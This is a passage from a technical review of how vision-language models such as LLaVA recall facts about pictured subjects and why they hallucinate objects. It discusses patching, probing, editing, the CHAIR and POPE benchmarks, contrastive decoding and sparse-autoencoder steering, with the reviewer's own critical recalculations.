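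Swapping the photograph instead of the words avoids this problem. Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures with the same request to name the subject, then copied the states of the image tokens at one layer from the first run into the second. When they copied at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the subject of the first picture. It mostly named the subject of the second only when they copied at about layer 20 of 32 or later. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, which is similar but uses a newer language model, the switch came at layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and at layer 24 with CLIP.

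These results conflict with the idea that the decisive information leaves the image tokens in the first attention layer. By layer 14, the question tokens could already have received information about the original subject through many layers of attention, yet new image tokens still override it. Cohen and colleagues asked the model to name the subject, not to give a fact about it, but the first step in retrieving a fact has to supply that name.

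### Recognition and recall in the wrong order

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) attribute the losses to the order of the layers. They argue that a text-only model looks up "Seattle" in its early layers, at the words "Space Needle", whereas LLaVA identifies what the picture shows only after the signal has passed those layers.

A probe at each layer was trained to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed, using the average state of the question's tokens. In three LLaVA-style models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the earliest layers. Google trained Gemma 3 on images and text together, while Qwen2.5-VL received unusually extensive training on images after its language model was complete.

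The probes show when information about the picture reaches the question, which may be later than when the model recognises the subject. ImageNet classes are also kinds of things, not particular people or buildings. Cohen and colleagues provide evidence that recognition can happen early. They held the image tokens in their layer 0 state until layer 20, so the language model could not process them further. LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still identified almost half of the subjects it had previously recognised, and the CLIP version over 30%, which suggests that much of the recognition had already happened in the encoder.

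A second method, attribution patching, located the layers involved in recall. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the subject's name or image tokens, then used gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer would repair the output. Text-only models had two important sites: early layers at the name, and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. When the subject was in a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, but the LLaVA models had only the late one.

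This test used only questions that the model had answered correctly. LLaVA can therefore retrieve some facts without the early site, and late recognition makes recall harder but does not prevent it.

### Recall losses and a possible remedy

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 models' answers about pictures with answers to the same questions when the name was given. For models built on a separate language model, the original language model answered the named version. As in the study by Cohen and colleagues, only subjects that the model recognised counted. Eleven models did worse with pictures. The last two columns of this selection show accuracy when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning first. With a picture, this meant describing the image and identifying the subject before answering:

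| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Once the model has written "Space Needle", its early layers can process the name as they would in any text. Written reasoning should therefore help most in the models that recognize the person or place latest. It halved the gap in LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 16 points to 8. But the gap stayed at 18 points in LLaVA-MORE and grew from 11 to 17 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less orderly answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though it had hardly any gap to close. Reasoning clearly helps for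 other reasons too, so these gains only weakly support the explanation.

The patching test, which is more direct, used 100 questions for each LLaVA model that the model got wrong and its original language model got right. The researchers recorded the language model's early feed-forward outputs at the subject's name and copied them into LLaVA at the position where a gradient estimate predicted the most benefit. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while copying them to random positions corrected 16%.

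That comparison is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the position by how much it favoured the language model's answer and reported the best range of layers. The copied outputs may also contain "Seattle" already. If they do, the test shows that LLaVA can use a retrieved fact when given one, but not that late recognition kept LLaVA from retrieving it.

The same experiment also tests timing with back-patching, which runs the model twice and copies the image tokens' later states into earlier layers. This gives the earlier layers a more complete representation of the building. If timing were the whole problem, back-patching should restore many answers, but it restored 13%, fewer than random patching did. In the two smaller models, however, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, which may still have been too early.

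Cohen and colleagues also found evidence that timing doesn't fully explain the loss. They separated the subjects that LLaVA-MORE could name with its image tokens frozen before layer 5 from those that needed more processing. Subjects recognised early should lose less, because more layers remain for recall, but they lost slightly more (18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP, and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP). Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present at the image tokens but doesn't reach the question any sooner, which would place the delay in the transfer from image to question.

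### How far the two accounts agree

In both accounts, the middle of LLaVA's language model is important for moving information. Basu and colleagues found that attention in layers 16 and 17 carries information from the phrase to the end of the question. Cohen and colleagues found that the model's choice of name becomes fixed around layer 20, and the late site in the gradient test is in the same part of the network.

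The early layers can also matter in both accounts if they do different jobs for pictures and names. In LLaVA they may establish that "this building" refers to something in the photograph, while the same layers retrieve facts when the question contains a name. This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' results but not with their claim that LLaVA retrieves facts about the pictured building from layers 1 to 4. If the building's identity reaches the question only in the middle layers, the early layers at "this building" cannot use it to look up the city. To decide between the accounts, I would run the model on a photograph of the Space Needle with a factual question, then swap in the Eiffel Tower, keep the question, and restore one layer at a time from the first run.

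Evidence from other models is limited. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues found that attention to the image increases only in the last layers. But when they disabled the 20 heads that attend most to the image, accuracy on questions remained at 68%, so high attention does not reliably show what the answer depends on.

In newer models that reason at length before answering, recognition seems to be the greater problem. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. The earlier studies excluded subjects that the model failed to recognise, so these results don't contradict them. The newer models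 can also write out the name before they answer, which turns recall into a text problem.

Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led a model to a wrong name and inserted a distinctive visual detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. This raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture. The details were strong hints, because the researchers used only those from which another model could guess the subject without seeing the image. But the result still shows that a model may contain enough knowledge to identify a subject and fail to search the image for the right evidence.

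*GraphSeer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B still answered fewer questions from photographs than from names, with 6% against 8% in one collection and 11% against 14% in another. But the model could name the subject in only 35% and 47% of cases, so failed recognition could account for the whole difference.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Basu and colleagues found that MultEdit worked best at layer 2, but edits in middle and late layers also had a fair degree of success, so the result does not confirm that the facts were in layer 2. Hase and colleagues had made a stronger version of this objection for text-only models, where patching results for individual facts were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

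The comparison may have been unfair, because patching restores a true answer from noisy input while editing inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In the task closest to patching, they gave the model a noisy subject name and edited the weights until it produced the true answer anyway. Even there, the patching results explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer alone. Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, so an edit in another layer can override it.

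*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Ordinary localization tends to find the second group because those components have a large direct effect on the logits. Editing them can fail when the question has a different format, since the fact is still available to other components. Edits to the lookup components held up better under such changes and under attempts to retrain the old answer. For the Space Needle, this would mean editing the layers that supply "Seattle" rather than the late neurons that promote the word, which are the kind changed in an edit to a caption word.

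This is a good reason to judge edits by more than the first answer they produce. It doesn't show that ordinary patching is a reliable guide, because the benefit came from a more detailed analysis of the mechanism.

In vision-language models, using patching to choose which layers to edit has offered a small advantage at best. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to the last three layers of Gemma 3 with edits to layers chosen by patching. With patching, the success rate rose from 94.8% to 95.2%. A stricter measure of whether the edit carried over to related questions rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but a stricter measure of whether other knowledge stayed intact fell from 19.8 to 17.4. A comparison with random layers would also have been useful, since the last three may be an especially poor choice.

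The location also depends on the wording of the prompt. With *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, patching placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, but ROME edits a fact at one layer, whatever the wording.

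Even within one experiment, where knowledge appears to be located can depend on the measure. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, computed the average difference between a model's states for images with and without an object. They then added this difference at one layer at a time and checked whether the model mentioned the object. They scored how evenly the effect was spread across layers, from 0 for a single layer to 1 for all layers equally. Averaged over six models, the score was 0.07 for mentioning the object but 0.93 for the increase in its logit. Deng and colleagues conclude from the first score that knowledge of objects is highly localized, but neither score shows where the model stores facts about an object. The second score suggests that nearly every layer can promote the object's word, though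 only a few do so strongly or cleanly enough to change the text.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested directly whether a model can retrieve one fact in several ways. They studied the text-only models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 facts for each. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", their method works as follows:

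1. They freeze the state of the name "Space Needle" after some layer, so that later layers cannot develop it further, and find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "Seattle".
2. They look for layers below this point that the name can skip. In a skipped layer, the model receives the states of a different building's name. The output of each remaining layer goes straight to the next remaining one.
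3. They skip as many layers as possible while the answer stays "Seattle". The remaining layers form a sufficient set.
4. They search again without the upper limit from the first step, so that the set may include later layers.

The first search needed an average of about five layers after the input embedding in LLaMA, ending near layer 5, and about seven in Qwen, ending near layer 8. A third of LLaMA's layer sets and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

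The second search found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, near layers 14 and 18 on average. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could combine the beginning of one set with the end of the other.

Patching and editing may give different results because retrieval takes several steps. If so, an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

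Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the later sets in normal operation. The intervention forces information along an unusual route, and the route depends on how the researchers fill the skipped layers. When they filled those layers with earlier states of the same name instead of another subject's states, the alternative sets ended about three layers later. But their search stops at the first set it finds, so there may be many more.

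Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a model must recognize a subject before it can recall facts about it. At each layer in a set, they tried to decode the subject's full name from its last token. This worked in at least one layer for only 12.9% of the first sets in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. The decoding method may miss names that are present in another form, but a model may also be able to get from "Space Needle" to "Seattle" without an intermediate state that contains a readable name.

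The later sets of layers could explain why recognizing a pictured subject late reduces recall without eliminating it. LLaVA-MORE, which uses a version of the same LLaMA model, answers 23% of questions from pictures and 41% from names. If some facts can still be retrieved in the middle layers, the model could recall them by another route when the name arrives there too late for the usual one. Hochman and colleagues tested only written names, so it is not yet known whether LLaVA-MORE uses these later layers to answer questions about a photograph of the Space Needle.

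## Measuring object hallucination and asking which part of the model causes it

Object hallucination occurs when a model states that an object is in an image when it is not. This is a more basic error than naming a pictured building correctly but giving the wrong city. If a photograph shows a man leading a brown horse across a field, a caption that adds a dog contains an object hallucination. "A man leading a white horse" instead gets an attribute wrong, "a man riding a horse" gets a relation wrong, and "a horse in a field" omits the man.

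Researchers define object hallucination differently. *Mirage Probes* (2026) separates invented objects from attribute and relation errors, and *H-POPE* (2024) tests attributes with separate questions. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) also count omissions as object hallucination, and use "fabrication" for inventing an object. The broader definition can mislead because a common test counts both omissions and fabrications as errors, although they may have different causes.

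### Counting absent objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the standard measure for captions, CHAIR. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Here are three invented captions:

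| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| "A man leading a horse" | person, horse | none |
| "A woman on a bench with a cell phone and a handbag" | person, bench, cell phone, handbag | bench, handbag |
| "A cat on a bed next to a laptop" | cat, bed, laptop | laptop |

Three of the nine mentioned objects are absent from the images, so CHAIR_i is 33.3%. Two of the three captions mention an absent object, so CHAIR_s is 66.7%. The subscripts stand for "instance" and "sentence", but i could be misread as "image", so checking a paper's formula is safer than relying on its label. Rohrbach and colleagues even introduce CHAIR as the share of words that are in the image, but both formulas measure mentions of absent objects, so lower scores are better.

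The CHAIR program checks captions only for the 80 kinds of object that annotators outlined in COCO. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person", and a separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because annotators outlined only dining tables, while people also write "table" for a coffee table. A caption that invents only a fence or a saddle still gets a perfect score, because neither is one of the 80 kinds.

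Caption length affects both scores. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the same models two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" (A) and "Provide a brief description of the given image" (B):

| Model | Instruction | Average length | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | A | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
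| LLaVA | B | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | A | 24.7 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | B | 116.2 | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | A | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP | B | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

CHAIR_s rises partly because captions that mention more objects have more chances to include an absent one. If each mentioned object has a 10% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a caption with two objects has a 19% chance of containing an error and a caption with eight has a 57% chance. CHAIR_i would stay at 10% for both, so its rise means that the additional objects in longer captions are more likely to be absent from the image. Rohrbach and colleagues saw a similar pattern within sentences, where the invented objects came at the sixth word on average, in sentences of about nine words.

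InstructBLIP's low scores are therefore partly due to its brevity, since a model that wrote nothing would have a CHAIR_s of zero. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions in the main test mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, but those captions were single sentences. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows the current practice of asking for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens.

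CHAIR catches errors that metrics of similarity to human captions, such as CIDEr, can miss. When Rohrbach and colleagues trained a captioner called TopDown directly to maximize CIDEr, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the image also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the problems of length and of matching words in free text. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The test has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

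- The random version picks them by chance.
- The popular version picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version picks the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

In 2023, InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. LLaVA's accuracy was between 50.8% and 54.4%, barely better than guessing, because it answered "yes" at least 95% of the time. Its F1 score on the random questions was 68.7, but a program that always answers "yes" would score 66.7. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"), and such a program has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

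Many of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. One "motorcycle" was a scooter, for example. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, with few errors in the random version and more in the other two. This is expected, because an object that usually appears in such scenes is more likely to be there unnoticed.

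They corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. These are average F1 scores over the three versions for some of the models, which date from April 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 94.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 94.1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 91.3 |
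| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 88.8 | 91.1 |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger model in the same family rose from twelfth to second. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models, because the old labels had counted those answers as correct. With scores this high, POPE is of little use for distinguishing good models. *DASH* (2025) re-examined images on which models had supposedly hallucinated an object, judged 22.6% of them ambiguous and called the test saturated.

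### Why an answer and a caption can fail differently

A POPE question names the object, so the model only has to answer "yes" or "no". It can fail because it is biased toward one answer, as LLaVA was in 2023. In a caption, the model chooses which objects to mention, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In the 2018 captions, "kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. Rohrbach and colleagues also stopped TopDown from naming absent objects and compared the new captions with the old. The words after an invented object differed 47.3% of the time, and one invented object could lead to another, such as a dog followed by a frisbee.

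*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that models answer POPE in a single token, so it cannot capture errors that build up over a sentence.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found that the models' captions and yes/no answers usually agree. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects it had mentioned in captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. But most of those objects were presumably in the pictures, which makes agreement easy. The share of invented objects that get a "yes" would be a better check, and it could be much lower.

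### The captioners of 2018

One explanation for hallucination is the language prior, a model's tendency to produce text that is likely given the wording and which objects commonly appear together, whatever the image shows. Li and colleagues found that in four models, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, which fits this explanation. However, an image encoder can learn from the same data that sinks go with toilets, so the pattern doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

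Rohrbach and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by comparing captioners' errors with the predictions of two simpler models. An image model estimated the probability of each object from the picture alone. A language model trained on COCO text ranked possible next words from the preceding words alone. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The language model's top prediction after "and a" was "fork", while the image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. This error therefore seems to come from the language prior.

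They then applied both comparisons to TopDown and four simplified versions of it. The full model mentioned absent objects in 10.8% of captions. This rose to 14.2% without attention, and to about 24% to 26% without the features that record where things are in the image. The less a version hallucinated, the more its errors resembled the image model's rather than the language model's. During training, errors resembled the language model's at first and the image model's later.

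These results link hallucination to the language prior but don't show that the prior was the original cause. The worst versions had lost spatial information about the image. A captioner that receives less information from the image must rely mostly on the previous words, so its errors will resemble a language model's even if the original fault was entirely visual.

### Testing LLaVA's encoder on the questions it got wrong

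Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, looked for the source of hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. They took the questions that the model had answered wrongly on the random version of POPE and gave the photographs to its CLIP image encoder alone. They then gave "A photo of a [object]" to CLIP's text encoder and used the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors to judge whether the object was present. This test was right for 83.0% of the questions, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucination comes mainly from the language model.

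The reported figures are enough to work out what kinds of error the sample contained. Let π be the share of questions where the object was present. The encoder test missed 1.67% of these objects. A precision of 83.7% also means that for every correct "present" there were 0.195 false ones. The overall error rate is therefore

$$0.0167\,\pi+0.195\times0.983\,\pi=0.170$$

which gives π ≈ 0.82. Out of 1,000 wrong answers by LLaVA, the two kinds of error divide like this:

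| LLaVA's error | Questions | Encoder test correct |
|---|---|---|
| Said "no" to a present object | 817 | 803 |
| Said "yes" to an absent object | 183 | 27 |

So most of the "hallucinations" were omissions. A program that always answered "present" would have been right 82% of the time, almost as often as the encoder. When LLaVA did invent an object, the encoder test also marked it as present in about 85% of cases. This is nearly the opposite of what Ren and colleagues concluded, at least for object hallucination in the narrow sense of inventing objects.

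The result isn't good evidence against the encoder either, because it depends on the similarity threshold for counting an object as "present". A low threshold would produce this pattern even if absent objects generally score lower than present ones. Comparing the two groups' similarities directly would avoid this problem.

The wrong labels in POPE make the omissions less certain too. LLaVA-1.5's recall in Ren and colleagues' main test was 72.8%, so it missed about 408 of the 1,500 objects labelled as present. By Neuhaus and Hein's count, about 140 of those objects were not in the images. If LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" to all 140, about a third of its apparent omissions were label errors, and the encoder test was scored as correct where it agreed with those wrong labels.

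### Comparing answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues also tested the language model. They compared LLaVA's probabilities for the next word when it received the image and the question (p_m) with the probabilities when it received only the question (p_u). Their main measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same:

$$D(p_m\,\Vert\,p_u)=\sum_w p_m(w)\log\frac{p_m(w)}{p_u(w)}$$

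The average divergence was 1.20 for questions that LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong. Two related measures showed the same pattern. The image thus had less influence on the wrong answers, as the language-prior explanation predicts.

A weak visual signal could also explain why wrong answers tend to be closer to the text-only answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability without the image. If a clear picture raises "yes" to 95%, the divergence from the text-only answer is 0.49. If a blurred picture raises it only to 60%, the divergence is 0.02. The answer for the blurred picture is closer to the text-only answer and more likely to be wrong, although the language model is the same in both cases.

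Ren and colleagues found a similar decline within longer answers. On varied questions about images, the average divergence fell from 1.36 at the first word piece to 0.42 at the thirteenth. This could help explain why objects mentioned later are less reliable, although the researchers note that many of the later words do not name objects.

Their remedy, NoLan, increases the influence of the image at each step. Where l_m and l_u are the logits with and without the image, it chooses the next word from

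$$l_m+\alpha\,(l_m-l_u)$$

In the basic version, α is 1. In NoLan-Plus, α is larger when the two distributions are closer. On the random version of POPE, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.0%. The reported precision and recall imply that the number of invented objects fell from about 93 to 32, and missed objects from about 408 to 358.

Subtracting the language prior improved accuracy, as expected if the prior were the main problem, but some of the gain may come from how answers were sampled. Ordinary decoding in this experiment draws the answer at random according to its probability, so a model that is 70% sure of the right answer still gives the wrong one 30% of the time. If the text-only model has no preference between "yes" and "no", setting α to 1 doubles the favored answer's lead in log-odds. This raises 70% to 84%, so accuracy improves even with no prior to remove.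 LLaVA's text-only answers were "yes" about 48% of the time, although individual questions may have had strong priors. A comparison with a model that always gives its most probable answer would show how much of the gain remains.

Si and colleagues did use such a model to test an older method, which subtracts the logits for a distorted image instead of those for no image. This method reduced omissions in LLaVA-1.5 but noticeably increased fabrications, especially on the adversarial questions. So a method can appear to reduce hallucination on POPE while making the model report more objects that aren't in the image.

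The evidence for NoLan is weaker for open-ended answers. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, the basic version reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers containing a hallucination from 76% to 75%, and NoLan-Plus reduced it to 68%.

### Evidence against the image encoder

CLIP makes mistakes about objects even without a language model attached. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) paired each image with one correct caption and 27 altered ones, most of which mentioned one to three additional objects. CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the correct caption the highest score for only 19.0% of images, compared with 3.6% for random guessing. The best model they tested, BLIP2, reached 48.7%.

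They blamed CLIP's training, in which the wrong captions are easy to reject. This also helps explain why CLIP is insensitive to word order. After they fine-tuned a higher-resolution version of CLIP on altered captions, its accuracy rose from 23.3% to 88.8%. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 with the fine-tuned model as its encoder raised its score from 80.2 to 83.2 on a hallucination test with unfamiliar objects.

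That gain is small compared with the encoder's. In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) argue that the image encoder can already detect invented objects, but that scoring a caption only as a whole hides this ability. They left both encoders unchanged and averaged the score of the whole caption with the scores of its separate nouns. Suppose "a horse in a field" scores 0.30 and "a horse and a dog in a field" scores 0.31, so CLIP ranks the caption with the invented dog higher. If "horse" scores 0.25, "field" 0.22 and "dog" 0.15, the averages are 0.257 for the correct caption and 0.233 for the one with the dog, so the correct caption now scores higher.

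On the COCO images, this raised accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2%. The image vectors had not changed, so they must have already contained much of the information that seemed to be missing in the original test. But the correct caption still lost for more than a third of the images, and fine-tuning both encoders worked considerably better. Oh and Hwang also point out that one version of LLaVA dropped from 85.4% to 81.2% on POPE with the fine-tuned encoder.

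### Information that the answer does not use

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compared the information in the encoders of six models, including LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, with the models' answers. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and selected 83 cases in which this hardly changed Qwen3-VL's output. Linear probes on the models' encoders distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases. Zhang concluded that the encoders register the change but the language models fail to use it.

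But the probes detected blur rather than objects, and the answer to "Is there a chair?" should stay the same if a blurred chair is still recognizable. Zhang also chose the cases because one model's output barely changed, which partly explains the low rate of changed answers. In a comparison group where blurring did change the output, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate, which suggests that the encoders captured less of the change in the selected cases.

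Even a probe that detected the object itself would not show which part of the model causes the hallucination. The test in *NoLan* used CLIP's vector for the whole image and its text encoder. LLaVA uses neither, and its language model instead receives the patch vectors through the projector. Suppose d is the difference that a sink in the image makes to a patch vector. With a single projector matrix W, as in the first LLaVA, this difference becomes Wd in the image token. If Wd is zero, the projector has lost the information, even if a probe can read it from the encoder. If Wd is not zero but points in a direction that the language model's weights hardly respond to, a probe on the image tokens would detect the sink, but the sink would still have little effect on the answer.

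The language model may also use the information and still give the wrong answer. For example, after it writes "a bathroom with a toilet and a", these words might raise the logit of "sink" by 2.0 relative to the best alternative. The image shows no sink, which lowers the logit by 0.5, so "sink" still leads by 1.5. Researchers could blame a prior that is too strong or visual evidence that is too weak, because both descriptions fit the same sum. Reducing the prior's effect to 0.4 or increasing the effect of the visual evidence to 2.1 would prevent the error. To learn which change works in a real model, and what else it affects, researchers have to intervene on the image features or on the language model's components.

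## Hallucination traced to the representation of the image

A single number in the vectors from LLaVA's image encoder rarely represents one recognisable thing. To remove a hallucinated dog from the image features without disturbing the sheep, researchers must first find the part of the vectors that represents dogs. Several recent studies do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Rewriting a vector as a few features

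An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the vectors of another model. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

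$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The first part of the loss L penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The top-K version drops the second part and keeps only the K largest activations.

Suppose image vectors had only two numbers and the SAE had three features, with the directions (1, 0) for horse, (−1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for grass. The encoder uses these directions as its weights, and the biases are zero. An image of a horse on grass has the vector (2, 1). The encoder computes 2 for horse, −2 for dog and 1 for grass, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1), which gives (2, 1) again. Setting the horse feature to zero would leave (0, 1), which is grass alone.

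Three features fit into two dimensions here only because horses and dogs rarely appear together. If a picture contained a horse of strength 2 and a dog of strength 1.5, its vector would be (0.5, 1), and the SAE's horse feature would activate weakly while its dog feature would not activate at all.

The loss does not require features to be meaningful to people. Olson and colleagues tested whether they are in the image encoder DINOv2 by looking for features that respond to a whole category of ImageNet classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Among 491,520 SAE features from all layers, 479 covered more than 99% of such a category. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the encoder's own 61,440 dimensions did. SAE features did clearly better than both alternatives on this test, but the 479 are only about 0.1% of the total.

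In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation of a feature predicts its behaviour. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation and two similar images, and asked it which image activated the feature more. For SigLIP 2 features and ImageNet pictures, it was right in 71.1% of cases with a written description and 71.8% with the feature's top images (guessing gives 50%). For photographs of birds, the figures were only 59.8% and 61.0%. Adding images that barely activate the feature raised the bird figure to 67.9%. Top images alone often leave open which of several properties the feature responds to, such as the presence of a pattern or its density, so a row of dog pictures is not enough to justify a label like "dog feature".

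### Contrastive Neuron Steering

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the output of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. The SAE has about 65,000 features, 64 for each of the output's 1,024 dimensions, and the researchers call these features neurons. Ten of them were among the 20 most active for every image and seemed to respond to general textures and areas of colour. The other highly active features vary from image to image and often correspond to things such as cats or grass, so the researchers call them image-specific.

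They then set groups of features to zero and ran the random version of POPE, the test that asks whether an object is in the picture:

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63% | 84.99 |
| Always active | 84.68% | 85.08 |
| Image-specific | 63.08% | 57.36 |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31% | 84.65 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are "the primary drivers of hallucinations". The result for the always-active features is informative because LLaVA still works without them, even though they have some of the largest activations. Random features are a weak control because hardly any of them are active, which was also the problem with random neurons in the caption experiments. Lyu and colleagues set the SAE to keep at most 20 features active, but they report that most of the top 40 have activations between 5 and 15, so the number evidently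 varies. Even if 40 were active, only 20 of the roughly 65,000 features outside the top 20 would be active, or about one in 3,250. A better control would be unrelated features that are equally active, such as the grass features when the question is about a dog.

The number of each kind of error can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 in the table, because the test had 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. Before the intervention, LLaVA missed about 195 present objects and invented about 267. With the image-specific features set to zero, it missed about 755 and invented about 353. About 560 of the roughly 650 additional errors were therefore missed objects, as one would expect from a model that has lost most of its information about the picture. The experiment shows that these features carry the content of the image, but it does not show that faults in them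 cause LLaVA to invent objects in ordinary use.

The same objection applies to Lyu and colleagues' noise experiment. As they added noise to the images, the set of most active features changed and LLaVA made more errors. Noise that destroys the picture would have both effects, whatever causes errors on clean photographs.

### The black apple and the dog that was a sheep

Individual cases provide more direct evidence, since they begin with an error on a clean photograph. In one, LLaVA answered that a black apple in a fruit bowl was red, and a feature for red strawberries was unusually active. Suppressing that feature changed the answer to "black", and so did amplifying two apple features. LLaVA got an attribute wrong here rather than inventing an object. If the bowl also contained strawberries, the feature was responding correctly, and LLaVA mistakenly assigned the strawberries' colour to the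 apple.

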